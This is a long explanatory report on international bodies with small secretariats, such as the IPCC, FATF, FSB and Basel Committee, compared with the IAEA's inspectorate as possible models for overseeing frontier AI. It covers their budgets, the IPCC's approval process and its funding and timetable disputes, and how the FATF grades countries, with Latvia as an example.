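# International bodies with small secretariats, from the IPCC to the FATF, as models for AI oversight

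## What are these bodies, and how do they differ from an inspectorate?

A handful of international bodies work worldwide with fewer than a hundred permanent staff each. They can do this because national agencies and unpaid experts do and fund most of the work. The permanent staff, known as the secretariat, organise meetings, support the teams and prepare the documents. An organisation built this way is a network body, whereas an inspectorate is an international body whose own employees enter sites and check facts. The best-known inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to the IAEA, its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

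The difference is easiest to see in who visits a country under scrutiny. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international rules against money laundering, sends teams made up mainly of officials on loan from other governments, supported by secretariat staff. Its annual report for 2023–2024 (FATF, 2025) lists supplying such assessors among the commitments the FATF expects of any country that wants to join. By contrast, the IAEA inspects enrichment plants using its own instruments and its own employees, who answer to it.

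### The four bodies

Besides the FATF, the usual examples of network bodies are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the Basel Committee, which writes rules for banks.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is the oldest of these bodies. In June 1974 the West German authorities closed Herstatt, a bank, in the middle of a trading day, and foreign banks that had already paid their side of currency trades did not get their dollars. At the end of that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, set up a standing committee of bank supervisors. It now has 45 members, which are central banks and supervisory agencies from 28 jurisdictions (countries or territories with their own laws). It has no founding treaty, and under its charter its decisions have no legal force. The members agree by consensus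 on minimum standards, above all on how much capital a bank must hold to absorb losses, and each member is then supposed to write the standards into its national rules.

Two United Nations agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, created the IPCC in 1988 to give governments a common account of what scientists knew about climate change. It has 195 member governments and no treaty of its own; the UN climate convention came four years later and is separate. The IPCC does no original research. In cycles of roughly five to seven years, several hundred scientists, whom the panel does not pay, write reports that assess the published literature. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus.

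The G7 governments founded the FATF in 1989 with 16 members, according to *GAFI Reporte anual 2024-2025*, Gómez Muñoz's (2026) summary of the FATF's latest annual report for Mexico's institute of accountants. The FATF now has 40 members: 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. These include Russia, whose membership the FATF suspended in February 2023; in October 2025 the FATF (2025) confirmed that the suspension still stood. Nine regional groups apply the same rules to another 165 members, which brings the total above 200 jurisdictions.

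The FATF began as a temporary task force, and ministers gave it an open-ended mandate only in 2019. Its main products are 40 Recommendations on what each country's laws and agencies should do, and evaluations of how far each country follows them. It also publishes a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring because of serious weaknesses. All members have an equal voice in its plenary, which decides by consensus and in confidence. The FATF calls this confidentiality essential to building consensus, but it also means that outsiders cannot see how members reached a decision.

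G20 leaders set up the FSB in April 2009, during the financial crisis, to succeed the looser Financial Stability Forum. It identifies risks across the financial system and coordinates the work of national regulators and standard-setting bodies, including the Basel Committee. Its 70 member institutions, which include finance ministries, central banks and regulators, come from 25 jurisdictions and 10 international organisations and standard-setting bodies. Russian authorities have agreed not to attend its meetings for now. The FSB has been an association under Swiss law since 2013. The FSB (2026) states in its accounts that its decisions are not binding. Its plenary decides by consensus and met four times in the last financial year, twice by video.

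None of the four bodies rests on a treaty, which fits the work they do. A finance minister can bring a country into the FATF or the FSB on ministerial authority, because joining gives no foreign official the right to enter a private building. Inspection needs a firmer legal basis. The IAEA's founding statute is a treaty, and the agency also has separate safeguards agreements with the countries it inspects. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 countries.

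### Headline budgets and staff

Gómez Muñoz lists six FATF budget lines for 2025, which total EUR 15.4 million, and a secretariat of 86 people from 27 countries. A year earlier, the FATF reported a budget of EUR 14.3 million and 68 staff, eight of them on secondment or loan from member governments. The two headcounts may not cover the same people, because the number of staff rose by more than a quarter while spending on staff rose by less than 9%. The higher count also comes from a summary.

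The FSB publishes audited accounts, but the Basel Committee publishes none of its own because the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the central banks' bank in Basel, houses and pays for its secretariat. The IAEA's regular budget figure comes from its *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), and the figure for safeguards (its checks on nuclear material) comes from its *Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget for 2026*. The number of inspectors comes from a press article, heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*.

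| Body | Latest headline budget | Staff | Members | Who does the substantive work | What happens to a member that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A few million Swiss francs a year, from voluntary contributions | Roughly a dozen in Geneva | 195 governments | Volunteer scientists, whose employers go on paying them | Nothing; members take on no targets that they could miss |
| FATF | EUR 15.4 million (2025) | 86 | 40 (38 jurisdictions, 2 organisations) | Officials of member governments and of the regional groups | Closer follow-up, then possibly the public grey list |
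| Basel Committee | No separate accounts; the BIS carries the cost | A small team, mostly supervisors on loan | 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions | Bank supervisors from the member agencies | A published grade from other supervisors; no penalty |
| FSB | CHF 15.2 million (year to March 2026) | 38 on average | 70 institutions | Officials of the member authorities, in committees | A published review and pressure from other members; no penalty |
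| IAEA | EUR 442.1 million regular budget (2026), of which EUR 172.4 million for safeguards | About 350 inspectors | 180 states | The agency's own inspectors and analysts | The agency's board can find the state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council |

The FATF and the FSB spend similar sums, but the FATF has more than twice as many people. Nine-tenths of the FSB's spending goes on staff, who are paid at BIS rates. Small items can also noticeably change budgets of this size. The BIS refunds American employees their US income tax, and this item rose in one year from CHF 0.45 million to CHF 1.6 million, which was more than a tenth of the FSB's spending. A change of a few per cent from one year to the next therefore means little.

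IAEA safeguards cost about eleven times the FATF's whole budget, but the IAEA has only about four times as many inspectors as the FATF has staff. Inspectors' pay can explain only part of the difference in spending. An inspectorate also needs laboratories, cameras, seals and analysts at headquarters, which a body that reads other people's reports can do without.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

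People describe all five organisations as doing "oversight" or "monitoring". Those words cover four separate tasks, which call for different evidence and different powers.

Assessing knowledge means collecting what researchers and practitioners have found and judging how solid it is. The IPCC's main reports do only this, and writing them doesn't require judging any government. The finance bodies do some of it too. Gómez Muñoz counts more than 840 contributions from universities, companies and think tanks to the FATF's work on new threats.

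Setting standards means agreeing on what everyone ought to do. The negotiators must be able to get the result adopted at home, so they are usually the officials who write the national rules. In June 2025, for example, the FATF finished revising its Recommendation 16, which covers the payer and recipient information that must accompany a payment. Agreement on a standard is not evidence of compliance. The FATF was the first body to set standards for virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies, and three in four of the jurisdictions that it and its regional partners have evaluated still comply only partly or not at all.

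Reviewing members means checking whether a government has done what it signed up to. The reviewers are officials of other member governments who do the same job at home, and they examine laws, agencies, court statistics and budgets. The FATF's reviews, called mutual evaluations, grade both a country's laws and how well they work. The Basel Committee compares national bank rules with the agreed text under its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), and the FSB runs its own peer reviews.

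On-site verification means checking a particular fact in a particular place, such as whether a store holds as much enriched uranium as its operator has declared. It requires a right of entry, instruments, and people whose employer has no stake in the answer. Of the five bodies, only the IAEA does this, and this task distinguishes an inspectorate from a network body.

Readers most often confuse review with verification, partly because both involve travel and use similar terms. In June 2026 the FATF (2026) took Algeria and Namibia off the grey list after what it called "successful on-site visits". The visitors meet ministries, supervisors, police and banks to check that promised reforms exist and are running. They do not search a bank's customer accounts for dirty money, which is the job of the national supervisor they are judging. A country can therefore earn a fair grade while one of its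 banks launders money that neither the supervisor nor the visitors have noticed.

Crypto regulation shows how much the choice of measure matters, even within review. Alongside the poor compliance figure, Gómez Muñoz reports a much more favourable one. Of the 67 jurisdictions that the FATF has identified as having significant crypto activity, which together cover 98% of the market, 57 have brought in, or are bringing in, the rule that the sender's and recipient's details must travel with a transfer. This second figure covers the places where most of the trading happens, and it includes jurisdictions that are still bringing in the rule. Neither figure shows whether any given exchange collects the details.

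Inspection has limits too. IAEA inspectors start from the records that each country's nuclear authority keeps, and they can enter only where the government lets them in. In a board text on Iran, the IAEA (2026) noted that for a year it had been unable to verify nuclear material that Iran had earlier declared. It could no longer rule out that some of the material had gone to weapons. Still, the inspectorate had produced a dated public record that it could not verify a specific quantity of a specific material, which a peer review can seldom do.

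### Why the arrangement is cheap on paper

Most of the people who do a network body's work are paid by other organisations. Universities and research institutes pay the salaries of the scientists who write for the IPCC. Senior officials of member governments chair the FATF's working groups and draft its new rules. The FSB does not pay its chair, and the BIS provides the FSB's offices, computers and accountants free of charge. These costs are in other organisations' budgets, so they don't appear in a table like the one above.

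A body that reviews governments has at most about 200 subjects, however many banks or power stations those governments supervise. In its new round, the FATF plans to have each country evaluated every six years, or about 33 evaluations a year, shared with the nine regional groups. If the number of banks in the world doubled, the FATF would have the same number of reports to write, though each would be harder to get right. An inspectorate's workload, by contrast, grows with the number of sites, and the IAEA has more than 1,300 to cover.

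Network bodies also use the powers of national agencies. A national bank supervisor already has the legal right to demand documents and enter premises, and its staff know the local firms. Peer reviewers draw on what those staff have found, so international officials do not need the same rights. But reviewers have little else to rely on where the national agency is weak or conceals what it knows.

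A small budget can still be insecure. Voluntary payments from some members for particular projects make up 34% of the FATF's budget, and in April 2024 its ministers promised more core funding so that it could plan ahead. The BIS funds 98% of the FSB's spending under an agreement that runs to January 2028.

Officials and researchers who want international oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, must choose between these designs or combine them. Several governments already run an AI security institute, a public body that tests such models, and the institutes could lend each other experts much as bank supervisors do. It is unclear whether governments would trust a small secretariat and a group of national testers to report on a rival's most advanced models, or would insist on on-site inspectors.

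## How does the IPCC assess a whole science on a few million francs a year?

The IPCC's central account, its Trust Fund, spent CHF 6.9 million in 2025, according to preliminary figures (IPCC, 2026). That year, 664 scientists joined the panel's seventh assessment of climate change. Most of the fund's money pays for people from developing countries and former communist economies to attend meetings. Very little pays for reading, writing or reviewing, because the people who do that work get their salaries elsewhere.

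### From outline to approved summary

An assessment consists of three long reports, each by its own working group, and a synthesis of the three. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and how people can adapt, and Working Group III ways of cutting emissions. The seventh assessment began in July 2023, when governments elected the British energy researcher Jim Skea as chair and a bureau of scientists from all regions to run the work with him.

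The first step is scoping. In December 2024 the bureau and selected scientists met in Kuala Lumpur to draft an outline for each report, and two months later they took the drafts to governments in Hangzhou, according to Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*. Ben Orlove, a lead author of an earlier IPCC report, explained in Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse* that an outline fixes the chapters and lists topics for each. Governments have to approve the outline, so they can influence a report before anyone starts writing it. The Pacific news service PINA reported that after Hangzhou a vice-chair of the panel, Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, complained that delegates had questioned terms such as "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels" and had cut or replaced them in many places. The topics are only indicative, so authors can still write about fossil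 fuels, but they no longer have an explicit instruction to do so.

Richer governments pay for their own delegates to meetings like these, and the host government usually provides the venue. The Trust Fund pays for one delegate from each eligible developing country and sets aside some money to help developing countries that host a meeting.

Governments then nominate authors, and the more than 280 observer organisations can do so too. The bureau chose the authors for the seventh assessment in August 2025, weighing expertise against region, sex and previous IPCC experience. The Trust Fund pays for authors from developing countries to travel, but the panel does not pay authors for their time, which is probably the largest single contribution to an assessment.

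Each working group has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The developed country's government normally pays for a technical support unit, a small office that organises the authors' meetings, manages the drafts and logs the review comments. France, for example, pays for Working Group I's unit. A fourth unit, in Japan, supports the IPCC's work on how countries should count their emissions. Together these units employ more people than the secretariat in Geneva, but their costs do not pass through the Trust Fund. The fund gives co-chairs CHF 50,000 a year if they ask for it.

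A report's lead authors normally meet four times, and they write and revise between meetings. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose writers sit in on the sessions, describes three rounds of review in its *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and only governments comment on the final version. Review editors, who are also unpaid, check that the authors have dealt with every comment. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 papers and handled over 78,000 comments. In October 2026 two of the three groups writing the seventh assessment were preparing the expert review of their first drafts, and Working Group III was still finishing its first draft.

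The last step is approval. Delegates and authors go through the summary for policymakers together, line by line, and a sentence stays only if no government still objects. The authors can refuse any wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. Delegates accept those chapters as a whole and do not edit them. The session in Interlaken, Switzerland, that approved the last synthesis report ran two full days over schedule. Over 650 people from 135 countries registered for it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023).

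### Does line-by-line approval weaken the findings?

Delegates try to change the text in their own interest. Quartz collected examples from Interlaken, where Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Norway softened language on cutting emissions, and China tried to remove a sentence on how fast emissions must fall to keep warming to 1.5°C, although it accepted the same numbers in a chart. These anecdotes describe attempts and don't measure how much the summary lost.

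The best-known loss of substantive content came in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved the summary on cutting emissions for the fifth assessment. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on his subject because each controversial sentence made some government uncomfortable. Delegates also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. David Victor, another author, criticised the removal of the charts in *Science*. In the same issue, Navroz Dubash and colleagues, who had also worked on the report, argued that any way of grouping countries has political implications. The charts remained in the longer technical summary, which governments do not edit line by line.

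In a more systematic test, published in *Science Advances* in 2016, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive versions of IPCC summaries to see what government review and approval had changed. The text usually grew, by 17% to 53% in the recent summaries. Governments asked for explanations and qualifications more often than they removed findings, and the researchers treated failures to agree, like those in Berlin, as rare exceptions. But some of the researchers, including Mach, had helped to run Working Group II's part of the fifth assessment, so they were judging a process they had worked on. Length is also a poor measure of strength, since a summary can grow by a third and still lose a finding that governments dislike.

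On this evidence, government approval does not generally dilute the science, but it can remove material on who is responsible and who should act, where governments' interests are most at stake. In return, governments cannot easily disown a text their own delegates approved. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* of April 2026, Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, described IPCC reports as the "formal science" delivered to the Paris Agreement and said IPCC authors had used them to push back on countries' arguments during the climate talks.

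### The glacier error and the review of 2010

The 2007 report of Working Group II gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, or sooner, if warming continued at its current rate. This was a serious mistake. The date came from a 2005 report by WWF, the conservation group, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article, and no peer-reviewed study supported it. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but it was published anyway. The claim was in a regional chapter and not in the summary that governments approved, so line-by-line approval gave nobody a reason to look at it.

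In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. Critics soon found that the same report also wrongly gave the share of the Netherlands below sea level as 55%, when the correct figure was 26%. The wrong figure had come from a Dutch government agency. In March the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented the world's national science academies, to examine how the panel worked.

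The council's committee, under the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August 2010. It judged the assessment process successful overall and did not propose to end line-by-line approval. But it found that review editors did not fully use their authority to make sure authors properly considered reviewers' comments, and that the 2007 report expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them. The panel also had no policy on conflicts of interest and no agreed way of correcting errors, and its leaders could serve for more than one assessment.

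Governments adopted most of the recommendations over the next two years. They created an executive committee to act between sessions, limited the terms of the chair and co-chairs, and agreed on a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. They also tightened the rules on sources outside scientific journals and on how authors express uncertainty. They did not follow the advice to put people from outside the IPCC on the executive committee, which consists of the panel's leaders.

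Nearly all of this added to the volunteers' work. The secretariat gained no fact-checkers, so a chapter's accuracy still depends on whether enough competent people review it unpaid and whether its authors listen to them. No comparably prominent error has surfaced in the two assessments since.

### A fund that is running down

The IPCC Trust Fund depends on voluntary payments. In 2025 it received CHF 3.8 million and spent CHF 6.9 million, so its cash fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million. It had also spent more than it received in 2024. The secretariat has responded by cutting travel where it can, planning meetings back to back and leaving a junior post vacant.

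Costs rise in the later years of a cycle, when drafts need review meetings, approval sessions and translation. The secretariat plans to spend CHF 8.8 million in 2026, 9.8 million in 2027 and 7.6 million in 2028. If income stays at 3.8 million a year, the fund would have 9.7 million left at the end of 2026 (14.7 plus 3.8, minus 8.8) and 3.7 million a year later. It would then run out by the end of 2028, before the synthesis report planned for 2029. The secretariat also worked out two cheaper plans. The table shows the cash each would leave, in millions of francs, if income stays at the 2025 level.

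| Course | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending as planned | 9.7 | 3.7 | −0.1 | −3.0 |
| Most author meetings online from 2027, less translation | 10.1 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| All meetings online from 2027, no translation, editing or printing | 10.2 | 10.9 | 11.7 | 12.5 |

The secretariat wants to keep CHF 5 million in reserve, enough to close the organisation in an orderly way. If it spends as planned, its cash will fall below that level in the second half of 2027. Contributions would have to rise by 52%, to CHF 5.8 million a year, for the IPCC to finish the assessment and keep the reserve. They would have to more than double to cover planned spending in full.

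The bottom row of the table shows that on present income the IPCC could finish the assessment and still have CHF 12.5 million left. It did work online during the Covid-19 pandemic, in the previous cycle. But the savings would come largely from travel that the fund buys for poorer countries, whose delegates would have to negotiate by video, often at night. The reports would also be published without professional editing or translation from English. The IPCC can therefore run on very little money, but much of what it would cut is what makes the assessment worldwide.

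### What the American withdrawal changed

For most of the IPCC's history, the United States was the largest contributor to the fund. In February 2025, weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, it sent no delegation to the panel's meeting in Hangzhou, the first American absence in the panel's history, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. Skea said then that Washington had not formally told the IPCC anything. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of the panel, together with dozens of other international organisations. The IPCC has no treaty, so a government can stop attending and paying at once. It can come back just as easily, because membership is open to any member of the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization.

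The withdrawal affected national contributions as well as the central fund. Katherine Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist, was a co-chair of Working Group III, and in early 2025 NASA cancelled the contract for staff in the group's technical support unit. Federal scientists stopped taking part. American universities partly filled the gap by forming an alliance to nominate authors through an observer organisation, without their government's help. The design thus proved fairly robust for scientists, who volunteer as individuals, but more fragile for support staff, whose pay depends on one government's decision.

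The share of the fall in income due to the United States is harder to establish. The secretariat's fundraising paper mentions "current geopolitical challenges" but names no country. During Trump's first term, several European governments promised to make up for lost American money. This time total payments have fallen, and in October 2025 the panel noted an "accelerating decline" in contributions.

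### Why governments cannot agree on a timetable

The panel's rules require governments to decide by consensus, and in the seventh assessment a minority has used this to block agreement on publication dates for the three main reports. The dispute concerns the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that governments hold every five years under the Paris Agreement. The second stocktake ends at COP33, the UN climate summit in November 2028. After the first, governments formally invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with the second.

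In Istanbul in January 2024, most governments accepted a timetable that would deliver all three reports by 2028, but a few objected strenuously. Carbon Brief reported that an attendee named Saudi Arabia, China and India as the main objectors. Five more sessions, in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa, also failed to agree on a timetable. The panel took between seven months and just under two years to settle the timetable in each of its first six cycles, but this time more than three years have passed without agreement.

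Work continued anyway because governments approved it a year at a time. They agreed on the 2026 work plan in Lima in October 2025. Skea told Carbon Brief that this worked because the competing timetables started to diverge only during 2027.

The governments that want later dates, of which India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya have been the most vocal, argue mainly on grounds of fairness. The bureau chose the authors only in August 2025, less than three years before the stocktake's technical phase closes in June 2028. Review periods would overlap, so a small ministry would have to read several long drafts at once. Researchers in poorer countries also face more obstacles to publishing, so a later cut-off date for literature would let more of their work into the reports. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya in IPCC matters, has said that the timetable leaves too little time to do research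 and publish it. Saudi Arabia and Russia add that the IPCC serves wider purposes than the stocktake.

The European Union, the small island states, the Least Developed Countries and many Latin American governments reply that an assessment published after the decision it should inform is of little use. Nearly 120 of the 664 authors made the same point in an open letter in October 2026, reported by Climate Home News and relayed in UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*. The co-chairs say they overlapped the reviews so that experts could see both drafts together. Luxembourg's delegates argued that the fair comparison was with the fifth assessment, because the pandemic had delayed the sixth.

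Past timetables partly support each side. One proposal would have Working Group III finish its report in September 2028, five years and two months after the cycle began. The equivalent report took six years in the fifth assessment and six and a half in the sixth, but only five years and one month in the fourth, which finished in 2007. The proposed pace would be faster than in the last two cycles and close to that of the fourth, although authors now have far more literature to read than they had in 2007.

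The argument from fairness has merit, but the states that make it do not speak for all developing countries. The Least Developed Countries have some of the smallest ministries, and they want the reports in time for the stocktake. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", and that some of the comments on inclusion were legitimate too. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that Zambia suggested in Addis Ababa that the panel could meet the 2028 date and still protect poorer countries by giving them more support and avoiding overlapping reviews.

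Delegates discussed paying for two representatives from each eligible country instead of one, but the secretariat estimated that this could raise the cost of completing the assessment by up to a quarter. That is a large increase for a fund already on course to run out in 2028, and the panel did not adopt the proposal. A government that wants wider participation has good reason to pay more into the fund.

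### Addis Ababa and the budget of December 2026

The Addis Ababa session opened on 12 October 2026, just after ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island states signed a letter criticising "entrenched interests" (AFP, *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports*, 2026). By the end of the week, delegates had narrowed seven proposals to four, which Bomzan lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026). Bomzan was writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours the slower side.

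| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Options 1 and 2 would deliver the last report only five months apart, but COP33 falls between the two dates. Russia called option 3 ideal, and Saudi Arabia had asked for much the same. The physical science report would be ready before the summit under every option. The sides disagree over whether governments will also have the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions, which bear most directly on what they should do and who should pay.

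On the evening of 16 October, Skea suspended the session without a decision. Some delegates from developing countries and small islands had already left to catch flights. Governments had not agreed a budget either, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting reported a "serious funding crisis". Without a budget for 2027, the work would have had to stop at the end of December.

The session resumed online on 1 December and ended in the early hours of 4 December with a budget for 2027 of about CHF 10 million. A French diplomatic source quoted in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* said the opponents of the 2028 dates had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work. They gave way when a coalition from five continents opposed them and China joined the majority. China had earlier been among the states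 pressing for delay, so the two camps are less fixed than six failures suggest.

The compromise settled less than the IPCC's press release implied. Governments postponed funding for some key meetings on which the reports depend, according to UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч*, which cites Climate Home News. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told Le Figaro that the press release was "optimistic" and even "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He accepted that work could continue, but under very difficult conditions. The budget also only authorizes spending. If the panel spends the full CHF 10 million and contributions stay at the 2025 level, the fund will have about CHF 3.5 million left at the end of 2027, less than the reserve the secretariat wants.

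Governments deferred the decision on the timetable to their next in-person session, in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the delay has already given the governments that wanted a slower timetable much of what they sought, without a vote and without any government having to defend a formal decision to publish late.

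## How does the FATF grade a country, and what follows a bad grade?

The FATF mostly judges governments, which the IPCC never does. The FATF cannot fine a government or give orders to a bank, but a country on its grey list can lose some of its foreign investment.

### Forty rules and two scores

The FATF's 40 Recommendations require governments to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, and to make banks check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious transactions. They also cover the supervision of banks, the powers of the police, help for foreign investigators, and the authorities' access to information on who really owns a company. Many of the duties extend to casinos, estate agents, lawyers and accountants, because criminals use them too.

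The FATF grades a country on technical compliance and effectiveness, and gives no overall mark. Technical compliance is whether the required laws and agencies exist. Assessors grade a country on each of the 40 Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. Effectiveness is whether the system achieves results. Assessors grade it as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of the FATF's 11 "immediate outcomes", such as convicting money launderers or depriving criminals of their assets.

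The FATF added the effectiveness score in 2013, after evaluation rounds that looked mainly at laws. A country's scores for laws and effectiveness can differ widely. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of the countries evaluated had satisfactory laws. According to the trade publication AML Intelligence (2022), only 43% of FATF members and 14% of the members of regional bodies had reached a high or substantial level of effectiveness.

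The FATF explains in a handout on its methodology that a country must demonstrate that its action is effective, so assessors do not have to show that the police are failing. Governments do this with statistics and real cases, which is easier for a country that keeps good records and has had plenty of cases.

### Latvia, the first country in the new round

The current round of evaluations began in 2024. The FATF (2022) plans to finish it in six years, whereas earlier rounds took ten on average. It evaluates countries sooner if their last evaluation is old, their risks are high or their financial sector is large.

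Latvia went first, which AML Intelligence (2026) reports was its own choice. It is not a FATF member, so MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's regional body, ran the evaluation. Regional bodies follow the same core rules as the FATF, set out in its *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023), and their reports count in the same round.

An evaluation starts well over a year before anyone sees a grade. The body in charge asks governments to nominate assessors and picks a team with specialists in law, financial supervision, police work and financial intelligence (the analysis of banks' reports of suspicious transactions). Secretariat staff join the team, keep the timetable and help write the report.

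Months before the visit, the country fills in a long questionnaire that lists its laws and powers under each Recommendation. It also submits evidence of results, including its own assessment of its risks. Before they travel, the assessors read all this, ask other governments how helpful the country is with their requests for information, and decide which topics need most attention.

The team was in Latvia for interviews from 4 to 15 November 2024. The end of the visit is also the cut-off date for the report, so the team does not count laws that come into force afterwards.

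The assessors then draft the report and propose grades. The government comments and sends more evidence, the team revises the text, and outside reviewers check it against reports on other countries. The assessors and the government usually meet to discuss remaining disagreements. According to the Cypriot university NUP (2026), delegates at the plenary challenge the draft's findings and negotiate changes before adopting it. The government therefore has several chances to raise its grades, but all the members make the final decision.

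A joint plenary of the FATF and MONEYVAL adopted Latvia's report in June 2025, seven months after the visit. The FATF (2025) expected to publish it late that year, after a last review for quality and consistency. According to eucrim's *MONEYVAL Sixth Round Mutual Evaluation Report on Latvia* (2026), it came out on 19 February 2026, so the published grades were based on a visit 15 months earlier. The table shows the effectiveness grades from MONEYVAL's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2026).

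| Grade | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| High | Understanding risks and coordinating policy; knowing who owns companies; using financial intelligence; recovering criminal assets; enforcing sanctions on the financing of weapons of mass destruction |
| Substantial | Cooperating with other countries; supervising banks and other financial firms; prosecuting money laundering; prosecuting terrorist financing; cutting off terrorists' funds |
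| Moderate | Supervising lawyers, accountants, casinos and other non-financial businesses |
| Low | None |

FATF's *Latvia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) rates Latvia's technical compliance as compliant with 13 Recommendations, largely compliant with 26 and partially compliant with one. The partial rating is for the Recommendation on trusts and similar arrangements, which the FATF had recently tightened and Latvia did not yet fully meet. The assessors treated the gap as unimportant because Latvian law does not recognise trusts.

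The effectiveness grades involve much more judgement. Latvia had seized over EUR 3 billion in suspect assets, mostly in connection with one bank's liquidation, but had confiscated just over EUR 300 million. The assessors still gave it the top grade for asset recovery, because important cases were waiting for court decisions. They graded prosecutions "substantial", the second highest grade, although they found that the authorities could not identify many of the offenders behind the largest schemes that had run through Latvian banks, and that too few companies had faced charges. The only "moderate" was for the supervision of professionals. The tax authority, which oversees more of these businesses than any other agency, ranked their risks in a way the assessors thought did not match the national picture, so it may be inspecting the wrong ones.

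In 2018 MONEYVAL gave Latvia no high grades, one substantial, eight moderate and two low. The FATF has since regrouped some of the outcomes, so the comparison is not exact, but both areas that were low in 2018 are now high. Pressure from evaluators was one cause of the improvement, and US action was another. In February 2018, before MONEYVAL's report appeared, the US Treasury proposed to bar ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, from holding accounts at American banks, and ABLV went into liquidation within months. Latvian banks then gave up much of the foreign business that had made the country risky.

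Every country now gets a roadmap of "Key Recommended Actions" to complete within three years. The Council of Europe's *Latvia* says that the country is in regular follow-up, the lightest kind, and reports back in June 2028. Countries with worse results report more often. If they have not fixed the faults after three years, measures follow automatically, and the FATF may raise its concerns in public (FATF, 2022). MONEYVAL has its own version of this procedure for members that still fall short on a core Recommendation, and in June 2025 Czechia, Georgia and Slovakia were in it, each over one Recommendation.

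### Getting on the lists and getting off

In the previous round, one of the triggers for possible listing was a grade of moderate or low on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low. Latvia's 2018 grades met that test. The FATF gave countries in this position about a year to improve before deciding whether to list them, and in February 2020 it chose not to list Latvia.

Most countries on the list have therefore had plenty of warning. The FATF added Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Iraq, and Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2026, 17 to 20 months after their evaluations were adopted. Each government first made what the FATF calls a "high-level political commitment" to an action plan with deadlines. The June 2026 statement, FATF's *grey list* (2026), lists nine items in Bosnia's plan, including a demonstrable increase in money laundering prosecutions and effective penalties for banks.

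To get off the list, a country has to complete its plan. The plenary makes an initial finding that it has done so, and an on-site visit then has to confirm this. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco passed this stage in June 2026 and left the list in October. Côte d'Ivoire took two years, Monaco a little over two, Bulgaria three and the Democratic Republic of the Congo four.

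Some countries have not reached that point. Haiti has been on the list since 2021 and Cameroon since 2023, and all their deadlines have passed. Syria and Yemen were added in 2010 and had largely completed their plans on paper by 2014, but war kept the visiting teams away for years, and both are still on the list.

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) lists 22 countries and territories as of June. Four were removed from this grey list in October and none were added, leaving 18. The separate black list, for countries that have serious weaknesses and do not cooperate enough to fix them, consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks all governments to apply countermeasures to Iran and North Korea, such as limits on financial dealings. For Myanmar it asks only that banks make stricter checks, but according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from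 Its Grey List* (2026), the FATF will consider countermeasures if Myanmar has not made more progress by February 2027.

### Why a list without penalties has force

In its June statement, the FATF asks governments only to take its information on grey-listed countries into account. It says that it is not calling for stricter checks on these countries and that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers.

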